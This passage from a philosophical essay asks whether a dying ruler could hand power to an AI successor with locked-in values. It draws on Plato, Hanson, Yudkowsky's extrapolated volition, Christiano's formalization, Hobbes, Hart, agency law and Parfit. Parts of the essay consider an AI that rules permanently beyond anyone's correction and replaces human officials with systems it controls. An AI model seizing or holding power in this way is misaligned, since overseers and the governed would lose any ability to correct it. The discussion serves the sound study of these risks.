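However, this reply doesn't account for the time it can take to come to value something. Rafael came to value football by spending weeks with it, and the founder might need ten years with the new poetry. If an institution restarts its stored judge for every case, the judge can respond to reasons, but it always encounters the poems as if for the first time and loses anything it comes to value. Copies of the founder could argue with one another, as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes, but they would start from the same convictions. To get the kind of argument MacIntyre has in mind, a founder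 would probably have to store some opponents as well, and few founders would want to.

### The doctor who came back early

Plato, in *Statesman* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), objects to fixed instructions without relying on any theory of valuing. A visitor called the Stranger argues that it would be best for a wise person to rule instead of laws. People and their actions differ, and human life is always changing, so no simple rule can be best for everybody at all times. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody act against his orders or ask a question, even when somebody has thought of something better.

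Plato's first illustration is athletic trainers, who give a whole class the same exercises because they can't work out what suits each body. Lawmakers likewise write general rules because nobody could sit beside every citizen for life and say what to do. A powerful enough AI perhaps could, and it would need rough general rules less than any human ruler does, so this part of Plato's complaint may favor the successor.

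A doctor expects to be away for a long while and writes down instructions in case the patients forget them. The doctor returns early and finds that the winds, or something else, have changed unexpectedly, so a different treatment would now be better. The Stranger asks whether the doctor would insist that nobody, doctor or patient, may depart from the written orders. That would be ridiculous in any real science, and the Stranger thinks it would be just as ridiculous to stop a skilled lawmaker who comes back, or another one like him, from replacing the old laws.

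Suppose the doctor in Plato's story told a patient with a bad cough to walk by the sea every morning because the wind there was dry. The wind has since turned damp, and the walks are making the cough worse. The doctor still wants the patient to recover, and only the belief about the wind has become false. But the patient has only the order to walk, and gets sicker by obeying it. A successor whose goal was the patient's recovery would notice the damp air and cancel the walks without waiting for the doctor. So the story, as Plato tells it, counts against fixed commands but not against fixed goals with changing methods.

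Now suppose that by the time the doctor returns, the patient is old and frail, and the only drug that stops the cough makes the patient too drowsy to recognize their children. The doctor has always assumed that the goal of treatment is recovery, having never had a patient who had to give up so much for it, but now decides that this patient is better off living with the cough. It is hard to say whether the doctor has adopted a new goal or understood the old one better. A successor with the goal of recovery would give the drug. Its makers could have chosen a broader goal, such as the patient's good, but then the successor would need a view of what that good is.

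A stored mind is more like a doctor who returns to check on a patient than like the written orders the doctor left behind, because it can respond to what has changed. But if it started afresh for each case, it would always remember society as it was when the copy was made.

A founder who distrusts every possible heir can also find support in the dialogue. Plato's Stranger thinks that true statesmen are extremely rare, and that without one the next best course is to forbid anyone to break the laws, on pain of death. The laws came from long experience, and their authors had to persuade the people to pass them. An official who knew nothing about government and ignored the laws for gain or to do a favor would do more damage than the laws do. If the founder's heirs would rule that way, strict instructions may well be better. But a founder's values at one moment lack the support those laws had,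 because nobody else has tested or agreed to them.

The Stranger also imagines a city that fixes the rules of medicine and navigation forever and prosecutes anyone who investigates either subject further. The young man replies that all the arts would be ruined and that life, already hard, would become unendurable. A successor that kept learning about winds and drugs would avoid most of this. It would refuse to revise only one thing, its view of what medicine and everything else are ultimately for. The Stranger mentions a popular opinion that someone with better laws may introduce them after persuading the state. The successor could listen to such a person, but no argument could change its final goals.

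### Whether a complex system can stay as it was

Hanson doubts that a system could keep its values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world, or competition might eventually favor whichever values spread best. Only a takeover would serve a founder, and Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to produce a takeover or stable values. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. Hanson concludes that MacAskill must simply be assuming a power that has somehow made its values stable. The only scenario Hanson finds remotely suitable is a single AI quickly outgrowing the abilities of all humanity, which Hanson thinks is unlikely.

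Some of Hanson's examples of changing values are weak evidence against a fixed successor. Firms and nations change partly because their members do, and software changes because programmers rewrite it. A founder would build the successor to prevent both kinds of change. Individual people are a better comparison, because each is a single mind whose values still change.

Hanson's *More Than Death, Fear Decay* argues that firms and large programs decay because they change their own structure as they adapt, which makes them more fragile and harder to adapt again. An owner who spends enough can keep most cars or buildings in nearly original condition by replacing worn parts, but these structural changes rarely come in replaceable parts. Programmers call this decay rot. It can happen while every bit on the disk is intact, so keeping five copies of a founder's file does nothing to prevent it. Programmers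 can slow rot by refactoring, which means reorganizing a program without changing what it does. By Hanson's account, they have mostly stopped it only in small, simple systems with stable surroundings, or by putting enormous effort into redesign.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees in a 2015 post. His main example is Linux, which Linus Torvalds first wrote for one kind of personal computer. Programmers have updated it heavily since then, and it now runs much of the internet. Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was. *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson's reply, distinguishes a system's content, which people can easily add or change without changing the rest, from its architecture, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. Linux could grow old and large because its core suited a stable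 problem. When a large system needs a different core, its owners mostly have to start again.

This may be more reassuring to a founder than Hanson intends. If the founder's goals are part of the architecture, and everything the successor learns is content, then each century of learning should make the goals harder to change. But once the world had changed so much that the old design no longer worked, somebody would have to move the goals into a new architecture, which is the kind of handover the founder wanted to avoid. AGI could make redesign much easier, so Hanson's point about its difficulty may not hold, but redesigns could then also happen more often.

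Hanson recognizes one clear exception to the pattern, some generalist species that have adapted repeatedly over eons without losing the ability to adapt. Hanson suspects that keeping this ability required giving up a great deal. The exception should not reassure a founder much, because a species lasts by replacing its members with slightly different ones.

Hanson also doubts that an AGI's values would form a separate module that engineers could hold fixed while everything around it changed. He mentions "many good reasons" for this doubt in his review but doesn't list them. Scheffler's account somewhat supports the harder case Finnveden described, in which an AI's values are spread across many habits and intuitions. But Scheffler was describing people, and engineers might build an AI differently. Experiments on learning agents are better evidence on this question than comparisons with firms.

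### Static or adaptable

Miller raised a similar doubt based on evolution. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an online discussion that began soon after MacAskill's book came out, Miller pointed out that "permanent" on an evolutionary timescale would mean tens of thousands of generations. At 25 years each, even 10,000 generations take 250,000 years. In that time, any inherited trait that helped people resist or evade the regime would spread, and a ruling family's inherited preferences would drift too. Other participants said that an AI might escape that drift, and Miller answered with a dilemma.

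An AI with locked-in values, preferences and priorities would be "static and brittle". Its subjects would eventually find a trick it couldn't counter, as gazelles would if cheetahs stopped adapting. An AI that could change its values and priorities might adapt faster than its subjects, but the regime would then no longer have the same goals, so it wouldn't be permanent in the sense that matters. Miller called this an intuition that could easily be wrong.

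A successor could keep its final goals while changing its methods as fast as its subjects changed theirs, just as cheetahs can evolve new ways to catch gazelles and still want to eat them. Miller's static AI is easy to beat because its preferences and priorities are fixed along with its values, but a founder doesn't have to ask for all three to be fixed.

A fixed goal can still be a weakness when everybody knows about it. If the successor will never let a patient die, rebels who seize a hospital can demand almost anything. A human ruler might become less willing to give in after rebels seize a second hospital. The successor could post better guards or move the patients, but it could not start to care less about them. So Miller's dilemma still partly applies even if the successor can change its methods, particularly when the founder's values are humane and absolute.

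Other people in the discussion questioned whether subjects could adapt fast enough to matter. One suggested that humans aren't in any consequential arms race with other mammals today, and that AI might outpace humans in the same way. Another suggested that surveillance could stay ahead of resistance, or that a government could control which traits spread by deciding who has children. In a related passage quoted in Hanson's review, MacAskill says that if one value system dominated the world, conflict and competition would no longer push its values to change. A ruler without rivals might never face an effective counter-adaptation. Miller answered that an AI exploiting people for their labor would eventually find something more efficient and have no reason to keep them, but that doesn't apply to a founder who wants the people protected for their own sake.

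The participant who raised surveillance also observed that animals' bodies have kept their own cells under control for several hundred million years. This only partly supports permanence, because individual bodies still get cancer and die, and the line of descent that lasted all that time kept changing.

Miller's timescale would also shrink in a nation of digital minds. Instead of waiting 25 years for a new generation, these minds could make altered copies of themselves in an afternoon and keep the ones best at avoiding control. The successor could redesign its own defenses just as quickly. The outcome would probably depend on who controlled more computers, and the successor would have a large advantage because it already held power.

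### An unfaithful copy can still last

A caricature might be easier to keep in power than a faithful copy. Simple goals are easier to store and test, and easier for other AI systems to carry out. A founder's doubts and exceptions would make copies of a stored judge disagree. Suppose the successor has reduced the founder's love of the language to a ban on foreign words. It would pass checks for drift and could enforce the ban for a million years. Human heirs who kept arguing about the language might stay closer to what the founder loved but lose power in a coup after two centuries.

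The caricature objection is therefore that the successor wouldn't be faithful to the founder, which gives a founder a reason not to build one. It isn't by itself a reason to think that lock-in would fail. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, a ban that nobody had a real chance of lifting would be locked in even if the founder wouldn't have wanted it. Hanson's and Miller's arguments do count against lock-in, but they apply equally to a perfectly faithful copy.

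## The view that the successor should follow the founder's values as they would have developed

The doctor in Plato's story came home, looked at the patient and gave new orders, and nobody would call that a betrayal of the old ones. A founder could likewise ask for a successor that rules by the founder's extrapolated values, meaning what the founder would want after more learning and reflection under stated conditions. The engineers would freeze the method for working out those values but let its verdicts change.

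People who hold this view agree with the critics who call a fixed AI a caricature of its founder that being ready to revise your values is part of having them. They also think it is unwise to freeze the founder's verdicts. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines somebody who gives an AI a definition of "liberal democratic values" that they would want to adjust after further discussion, and asks whether they would want to be stuck with that first attempt a million years later.

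A successor could therefore revise a great deal without value drift, as long as the founder would have hoped for the changes, but somebody has to work out which changes the founder would have hoped for.

### Extrapolating one person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond he wants. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A obeys Fred's decision but ignores what Yudkowsky calls his volition, because Fred wanted the box only for the diamond.

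A successor with fixed goals could handle that case, since only a belief was wrong. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI inspecting Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that if he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. A successor built on this principle might refuse to carry out a purge the founder ordered because of an old grudge.

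Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. He proposed this for humanity as a whole, partly so that whoever built the AI would get no special say. Applying the method only to a founder removes that safeguard and also makes the prediction harder. Yudkowsky thought an AI might predict what share of the world's population would agree on something much more reliably than it could predict any individual. Someone would also have to choose which people the founder is imagined growing up with.

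Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the person contradicts themselves, for example by complaining whether or not they get a banana.

On this approach, a distant future self's warnings should count for more than its positive requests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people would eventually attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the same document, he decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting design because they could make the design too hard to improve. If spread and muddle became too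 great, a young AI would stop guessing and call a programmer, or shut down. After the founder's death, there might be no programmer with the authority to answer, and a shutdown would leave the country without a ruler.

The method also needs a rule about which influences count as reflection. *Normative extrapolated volition*, an article about applying the idea to individuals, separates valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the brain. The person's own standards, meaning those they would endorse, are supposed to determine which is which. The article also says that taking a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right, because the calculation starts from your mind as it actually is. This is an advantage over the founder staying in power, because a stroke or ten years of flattery could change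 a living ruler but would not change what the successor was trying to work out.

### Christiano's construction

Yudkowsky called the calculation itself "something complicated". The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal of this kind exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find the right values instead of listing them. Christiano did not consider the result an adequate way to control AI, but it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

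The construction starts with H, a mathematical description of one particular human brain. The definition of H specifies a search through possible models for one that explains data from scans of that brain. The construction also uses T, an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. Nobody could build T, but a mathematician can define exactly what it would do with any program.

The definition then lets H use T. The simulated person can think for as long as they like, and can create companions by copying themselves or simulating other people. They can also study philosophy, run experiments and design better ways of thinking. Eventually the process returns a number, U, and the real AI's only goal is to maximize U.

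The AI could affect U, even though U is a number defined by pure mathematics, because the people inside the calculation have unlimited computing power. They could work out what the real AI does and return a high number for U if it governs as they think it should. Christiano explained in the online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* that they could even encourage the AI to replace itself with a very different sort of agent.

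The AI can reason about how the calculation would come out without anyone running it, much as you can know that the product of two enormous even numbers is even without multiplying them. For example, an AI about as intelligent as a person could guess that most people would not reward it for torture.

As with an ordinary goal function, the AI would choose the action with the highest expected score. Suppose H is a model of the founder, and the AI has to divide the electricity between the hospitals and the digital minds. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the founder, after reflection, would count every copy as a person, and a 30% chance that the founder would count all the copies of one inhabitant as a single person. It might expect these scores:

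| Action | U if every copy counts | U if the copies count once | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the electricity to the computers | 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Leave it with the hospitals | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Ration both and build power stations | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The AI would ration the electricity. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how an AI unsure of the founder's considered view could have a reason to compromise that an AI certain of its goal would lack.

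### What could go wrong inside the calculation

One reader in *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined being kidnapped and put in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question. After ten years, the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that somebody with unlimited computing power would probably start by making a pleasant place to live and a community to work with. But he accepted that the person's values could change in other ways. They would soon realize that they existed only in a hypothetical situation, for example, and might start to care more about hypothetical people.

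Other readers doubted that comfort would help. Somebody who could create an attractive companion might never work on the question. The first person would also have to keep their own values from drifting while organizing a society whose values didn't drift either, which one reader thought was far too hard for one person. It might be harder still for a founder used to giving orders. The simulated founder would have complete power over every critic they created, and could delete any they found annoying.

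Another worry was that the simulated people might be selfish and make the AI serve them instead of the people outside the simulation. A founder who feared death would be especially likely to do this. The simulated founder might return a high number only if the AI built a working copy of them and made it ruler. That result might be faithful to the original founder, who was selfish too, but the original would gain nothing from it.

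Even a perfectly defined goal might be useless to the AI at first. One reader imagined replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the scans that no practical computer could reverse. An unlimited search could still recover the scans, so U would be as well defined as before, but the AI would not know what the person wanted. The reader suspected that raw brain scans might be little more helpful to an early AI. Another feared that the AI would consume the world's resources trying to work out the answer. One suggested remedy was for the AI to learn from people's existing understanding of one another, or to ask them.

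Consulting a person is central to *Implementing our considered judgment*, a later scheme of Christiano's. Its program answers questions by predicting what the person would say after careful thought, and it consults them on a random sample of about 1% of the questions. If it answered 10,000 questions a year, the person would help with about 100. This would be a useful check on a successor while the founder was alive. After the founder's death, the program could consult only a stored copy of the founder, so it would be learning to match the copy.

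### Two founders from one

Suppose the engineers solve all of these problems and can calculate what the founder would think after 50 years of reflection. They still have to decide what happens during those years, including whom the founder meets first.

In one version of the calculation, the founder spends the first ten years with religious critics. They remind the founder of the nuns who fed strangers during the famine, and the founder gradually adopts their faith, which holds that each person receives one soul at birth and that a copy of a digital mind is therefore only a close likeness. When secular critics arrive later, the founder finds their arguments clever but a little cold.

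In another version, the secular critics come first. They ask what the founder misses about a brother who died in the war. The founder lists the brother's memories, plans and jokes, and the critics point out that a copy would have had all of them. By the time the religious critics arrive, the founder sees belief in souls as something left over from childhood.

Both versions of the founder eventually hear the same arguments, and each is calm, consistent and glad to have met the right people first. The religious founder leaves the electricity with the hospitals after weighing one inhabitant against a city of half a million, while the secular founder weighs a million people against that half a million and moves it to the computers.

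Philosophers have used cases of this kind to question whether an idealized version of a person can settle what that person values. A person's goals aren't stored in one place, so the person has to decide through reflection what their wishes, habits and intuitions add up to, with no separate answer to check the result against.

Giving the founder all the relevant facts is not a neutral way to choose the conditions, because facts don't determine how much loyalty should count against mercy. A mind that knew everything might also be too strange for the founder to recognize, and it might want things that nobody could explain to the founder.

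The founder could choose the conditions for reflection before dying, but they would probably invite critics they already half agreed with, which would partly determine the result. The engineers could instead ask the reflecting founder which conditions were best. However, a religious founder and a secular one would each recommend the kind of education they had received, and a brainwashed founder might recommend brainwashing.

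Finnveden and colleagues suggest running many copies and varying the order of their briefings. This would reveal the disagreement but not settle it, because the share of copies reaching each conclusion would depend on how many met the religious critics first. Moving in small steps, with the founder approving a week of reflection and then a month, would prevent some obvious disasters, but both educations could consist entirely of small steps that the founder approved.

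The case of Fred and Steve contains a value judgment too. Fred wants to kill Steve, and he also wants not to be ruled by hatred. Yudkowsky sides with the second wish, as most people would. But some rulers are proud of being ruthless and ashamed of their moments of pity. A successor modeled on the person such a founder wished to be could be crueler than the founder ever was.

Some people hope that careful reflection would lead to the same values regardless of who does it or how. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes AI researchers who say that, if they do the job properly, it shouldn't matter who does it. If so, a founder would gain little by having the successor modeled on their own values, because one modeled on anyone else would rule in the same way. But if reflection can lead to different values, the conditions chosen for it help determine which ones the successor adopts.

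The two founders might still agree on a lot. Neither would let the patients die for entertainment, and both might prefer rationing to an immediate choice. Where the possible results differ, Yudkowsky would have the AI keep options open. That is sensible when a decision can wait, but someone has to decide tonight where the electricity goes.

### Whether a ruler would want to be bound

Some optimists about concentrated power doubt that a secure ruler would bind themselves to anything. They imagine one person who has no rivals left and controls a loyal superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. That ruler could keep changing their mind for centuries. Locking in today's opinions would mean giving up that freedom, which people rarely do when nothing forces them to.

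The optimists also expect secure rulers to become better people. They argue that many rulers did terrible things because they were competing or because their subordinates lied to them. Leopold II's agents brutalized people in the Congo to get rubber. A Soviet official promised Khrushchev that the Ryazan region would triple its meat production, and the region slaughtered so many animals that later production collapsed. An all-powerful ruler would not need the rubber, and an honest AI would have shown that the promise was unrealistic. Critics who called such a ruler a tyrant would pose no danger, and the ruler could ask the AI whether they had a point.

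This seems plausible for someone who starts with some concern for others. The optimists accept that a truly cruel ruler might only become more consistently cruel. No ruler has ever been this secure, so the argument extends ordinary psychology to a situation nobody has experienced. It also assumes the ruler will ask the AI awkward questions and won't order it to flatter them.

A founder may have motives that outweigh the loss of freedom. If the founder expects to die, their freedom to reconsider will soon end anyway, and the practical choice is between an AI and human heirs. In that case, the founder gives up much less by binding the AI than by binding themselves.

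Other founders would accept the optimists' forecast but dislike what it predicts. A revolutionary who has spent 40 years fighting landlords may expect to be mellow and forgiving at 300, and may see that as surrender. Such a founder would want to act now against their later self, as the young Russian does in an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

A founder may also fear being persuaded by manipulative arguments. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai warns that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning good. Judging by comparable fields, Dai thinks this could take at least several decades. Until then, a ruler who can't tell a good argument from a manipulative one has some reason to stop listening. But this supports only a temporary freeze, and the ruler would need an independent way of knowing when it was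 safe to end it, since a manipulative AI would presumably say it was safe already.

The optimists are probably right about rulers who feel safe, expect to live and trust themselves, but those rulers have little use for a fixed successor. Most rulers who ask for one will feel unsafe, expect to die or distrust themselves, so the behavior of secure rulers is weak evidence of what they would do. Extrapolated values suit a founder who fears only death. They are much less attractive to a founder who fears becoming a different person, because the method is designed to predict how the founder would have changed and make the successor follow the resulting values.

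### How much change to allow

A founder who accepts this position has to decide how far the extrapolation may go. The successor could make only the changes the founder would accept as soon as somebody explained them. It would then open the right box for Fred and drop price controls that emptied the shops. But it would probably still ban the young poet's work, because the founder might have needed ten years to come to love it. If the successor instead extrapolated 50 years of the founder's reflection, it might protect the poems, but it might also conclude that nations don't matter and stop putting the founder's own people first.

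The founder could exempt a few commitments from reflection, such as a ban on torture. Yudkowsky considered writing a bill of rights into the AI's starting design but decided against it because he thought any list of ten rights would get at least three wrong. A founder might accept that risk for a commitment they would never want to reconsider. But each exemption permanently fixes a judgment that the founder may have gotten wrong.

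Alternatively, the founder could look at the result before the AI takes power. Yudkowsky discusses appointing a Last Judge, who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But even a good future would contain something shocking. He points out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A founder who vetoed everything shocking would end up close to the values they started with, but giving up the veto would mean trusting an AI whose values they might not recognize.

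Yudkowsky thinks it is silly to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be resisting conclusions you would have reached yourself. But he also says that, between humans, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Suppose the founder is shown a predicted future of dark hospitals and running computers, and the engineers explain that the founder would approve of it after 50 years of reflection. If the founder listens to every reason and still says no, the engineers have to choose whether to obey the founder or a predicted version of the founder who will never exist.

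## The view that the founder would no longer be ruling

If the engineers obey the prediction, they overrule a founder who is present, in the founder's name. A similar objection applies to a successor that predicts the founder perfectly, because it might give the founder's answer to every question without the founder ruling.

"The founder still rules" can mean that the founder's values prevail, so what the founder cared about determines whether the hospitals keep their electricity. It can mean that the commands get their authority from the founder, so officials must carry out the order to cut the power because the founder authorized it. Or it can mean that the founder personally hears a case and decides it.

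In human politics, a government can follow a founder's values, act on the founder's authority, or carry out the founder's own decisions without doing all three. A cousin who agrees with the founder about everything could overthrow the founder and govern by the same values. A regent who governs while the founder is ill acts on the founder's authority but may get every decision wrong. A founder who pardons an old friend despite believing in equal justice makes the decision personally but violates their own values.

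A perfect copy is in the same position as the cousin. Copying the founder's mind is enough to make the founder's values prevail. But whether one agent may act for another depends on things outside both minds, such as a commission, a law and other people's willingness to accept it. The founder also takes no part in a decision that the copy makes 200 years later. The founder can sign power over to the copy, which the cousin's victim never did, so the dispute is about what effect the signature has after the founder dies.

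### Actors and authors

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes separates doing something from having the right to do it. In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he borrows the word "actor" from the stage for someone who speaks and acts for another person. The author is the person who "owns" those words and actions, much as people own goods. Authority is the right to do an act, and the actor gets it by commission from whoever has that right. A treaty that an ambassador signs within the terms of the commission binds the king as if he had signed it himself, but if the ambassador only pretended to have a commission, it binds the ambassador alone.

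A living founder could be the author of an AI's actions in this sense, even in cases the founder had never mentioned. In the chapter *Of Civil Laws*, Hobbes considers an ambassador whose written instructions don't cover a case. The ambassador should do whatever reason suggests would best serve the sovereign's interest. Hobbes calls this "fidelity". So the AI could fill gaps in its instructions, as long as the founder was there to own or disown the results.

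Hobbes also lists things that an actor can represent but that can't be authors. An overseer can act in the name of a hospital or a bridge, but his authority has to come from its owners or governors, because these things can't authorize anyone. Ancient pagan gods held land and goods through officials who acted for them, and Hobbes thinks those officials got their authority from the state, because "an idol is nothing". He doesn't put dead rulers on this list, but they seem to belong there. A government can keep invoking a dead founder, as North Korea did when it made Kim Il Sung its eternal president, but the founder can't approve or reject anything it does.

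Hobbes thinks each subject authorizes a common representative and thereby owns what the representative does, so the founder acts on the subjects' behalf and was never the ultimate author. When the founder dies, the subjects need a new representative. In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, Hobbes calls succession an "artificial eternity of life" and leaves the choice of heir to the reigning monarch. The heir doesn't have to be a relative and may even be a foreigner. A founder could argue that the same right allows choosing a machine, though Hobbes didn't have machines in mind.

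On Hobbes's account, the heir becomes the monarch in their own right as soon as the old monarch dies. The heir can also repeal the founder's laws, since *Of Civil Laws* holds that nobody can be bound only to themselves, because whoever can bind can also release. A fixed successor would never want to repeal them. But Hobbes counts people as free if they can be free whenever they choose, so by his test the successor would be sovereign even if it kept all the founder's laws forever. If the engineers kept the power to correct the successor, they would be sovereign instead. Hobbes says the same about Sparta, where the kings led the armies but sovereignty lay with the officials who could limit them.

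### Laws that outlive their makers

Hobbes argues that when a conqueror lets a defeated people keep their old laws, these become the conqueror's laws, because the lawgiver is the one "by whose authority they now continue to be laws". The founder's rule about protecting the nation's people would likewise become the successor's rule, which the successor keeps in force by not repealing it.

Hobbes adds that a crafty interpreter can give a law a meaning contrary to the sovereign's, and so become the lawmaker. Honest interpreters raise a related problem when nobody above them can correct a mistake. If the successor reads "people" to include every copy of a digital mind, that is what the law will mean.

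A founder could reply that courts routinely enforce laws made by legislators who have since died. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses an English example in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In 1944, prosecutors brought a Scottish medium, Helen Duncan, to trial under the Witchcraft Act 1735, long after everyone who had voted for it had died. The Act made it a crime to pretend to practice witchcraft, as ICLR's *Smoke, spirits and statute* explains, and by the twentieth century prosecutors used it only against fraudulent mediums.

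In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart asks whether this is possible if law is simply the command of someone people habitually obey. Nobody in 1944 habitually obeyed George II's Parliament, and everyone who once had was dead. Hobbes would say that the current sovereign had approved the Act by leaving it alone. The legal theorist John Austin explained the legal force of customs in a similar way. But Hart found it implausible to treat silence as a command, according to EBSCO's summary, *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart*. Many members of the 1944 Parliament had probably never thought about the Act.

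Hart argues that a legal system rests on a rule of recognition, an accepted rule for identifying what counts as law. According to *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the rule may identify law by an authoritative text, a legislature's enactments or the declarations of particular people. In Britain, officials accepted that what Parliament enacts stays law until Parliament repeals it, whoever its members are.

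This result is better for the founder than Hobbes's. If the nation accepts a rule that the founder's declarations are law forever, the founder's authority is, in one reasonable sense, still a source of law two centuries later. But the founder can't supply that acceptance, and if people withdrew it, the authority would end even if every copy of the specification were intact. A successor could keep ruling by force, but it would then be hard to say that people had to obey because of the founder.

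The successor might also replace every judge, minister and soldier with AI systems that it controls. The only officials left to accept the rule would then be parts of the successor, and "the founder's authority" might be only the successor's practice of citing the founder.

The Duncan case is also an awkward precedent for a fixed successor. George II's Parliament made it an offense to pretend to conjure spirits, but a jury convicted Duncan after hearing the evidence. The 1735 Act was still in force on the authority of a Parliament that could abolish it. After the conviction, spiritualists campaigned against the Act, and Parliament replaced it in 1951.

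Lawyers could trace the successor's new commands back to the founder, as they trace a minister's regulations back to a statute, but they could trace a human heir's commands back to the founder's will in the same way. Suppose the founder had named a nephew as heir, and the nephew then gave the country's farmland to his friends. The nephew's title would come from the founder, but few people would conclude that the founder was still ruling.

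### When a principal dies

A power of attorney raises a smaller version of this problem. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent has actual authority to take an action when what the principal has conveyed makes it reasonable to believe that the principal wants it taken.

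An AI that predicted the founder perfectly would do the second part very well, because it would know the founder's wishes better than any lawyer could. But knowing what somebody wants is different from being under their control. For example, a burglar who takes your old sofa isn't acting as your agent, even if he correctly guessed that you wanted it gone.

Under the California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* provisions, as they stood in 2010, an agent's power normally ends when the principal revokes it, dies or loses the capacity to make contracts. An exception covers anyone who deals with the agent without knowing about the death, so a grain merchant who signed a contract with the founder's AI before the news came out could still enforce the contract. The exception doesn't let the AI keep signing contracts once everybody knows the founder is dead.

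An agent's completed actions also remain valid after the principal dies. The Michigan Supreme Court explained in *In re Est of Eugene T Capuzzi MD* (2004) that such actions no longer need any authority. A founder could use this reasoning to defend the handover itself, since a transfer of the army and the treasury made before the founder's death would already be complete. But the successor would then either own the army or make each later decision as an agent whose principal was dead.

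A legal power "coupled with an interest" survives the death of the person who granted it. A typical example is a lender's right to sell a borrower's house if the loan goes unpaid, which would be worth little if it ended when the borrower died. The founder could imitate this by giving the AI its own stake in the power grid. The AI could then keep running the grid after the founder's death, but it would be protecting its own stake, as the lender does.

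None of this would stop a real dictator, because agency law mostly deals with money and property, and a founder who controls the legislature could decree that an AI's authority continues after the founder's death. Whoever enforced the decree afterwards would be keeping it in force, which raises the disagreement between Hobbes and Hart again. The agency rule is more useful for the reason behind it, which is that an agent acts for someone who can tell it to stop, as a dead founder cannot.

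### Whether an emulation would be the founder

The founder could avoid all these problems if the copy were the same person as the founder. Then the founder would not have died, and no authority would need to pass to anyone.

Parfit (1984) tests this idea in *Reasons and Persons* by imagining a machine that scans his body, destroys it, and builds an exact copy, his Replica, on Mars. Some people think he has traveled to Mars, while others think he has died and somebody just like him has begun to live. In a later version, the scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days left. He talks to his Replica by two-way television, and the Replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book.

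In this version, Parfit thinks the Replica is clearly somebody else, who feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. Two white billiard balls can likewise be exactly alike and still be two balls. But he also argues that having a Replica is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links.

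Suppose an emulation of a dying founder raises the bread tax on Monday while the founder is asleep. The founder didn't raise the tax. The founder dies that night, and on Tuesday the emulation lowers the tax again. The emulation didn't change overnight, so if Monday's decision wasn't the founder's, it is hard to see why Tuesday's would be.

One possible answer is that some accounts of identity require that there be no rival candidate, and the founder's death removes the rival. But then the founder would become the author of the emulation's decisions by dying, which seems like the wrong sort of event to have that effect. This answer also wouldn't help an institution that ran a thousand copies at once and had them vote, because the copies on the losing side would have as good a claim to be the founder as those on the winning side.

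Parfit's own view is more favorable to the founder, because he thinks identity isn't what matters. An emulation restarted from its original state would remember the day before the scan as clearly as the founder did when scanned. In that respect, it would be more closely connected to the founder at the time of the scan than the founder would be after living another 40 years. A founder who cares only about the person they are today could reasonably prefer the emulation to living on.

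That may settle whether the founder has something worth wanting, but public office works differently. Parfit thinks that a 90-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize might no longer deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20, because so little connects the two men. This is plausible for punishment but would be strange for a presidency, since a president who had a religious conversion would start to lose the office, while a stranger with a good enough copy of the old president's memories would start to gain it. People who elect or obey a ruler usually want to know which individual holds the office, partly so that they can hold that individual responsible.

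### Whether a trained model would be

A model trained on the founder's speeches is less plausibly a continuation of the founder than a full replica would be. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, apply Parfit's ideas to both kinds of copy. A full replica would retain everything about a person's psychology, possibly including conscious experience, and they think it would extend almost the whole person. A "zombie" replica would use information about the person to act as that person would, without experiencing anything. Nothing of the founder would continue in a zombie replica if psychological connections require consciousness, but at least a "sliver" might if they don't.

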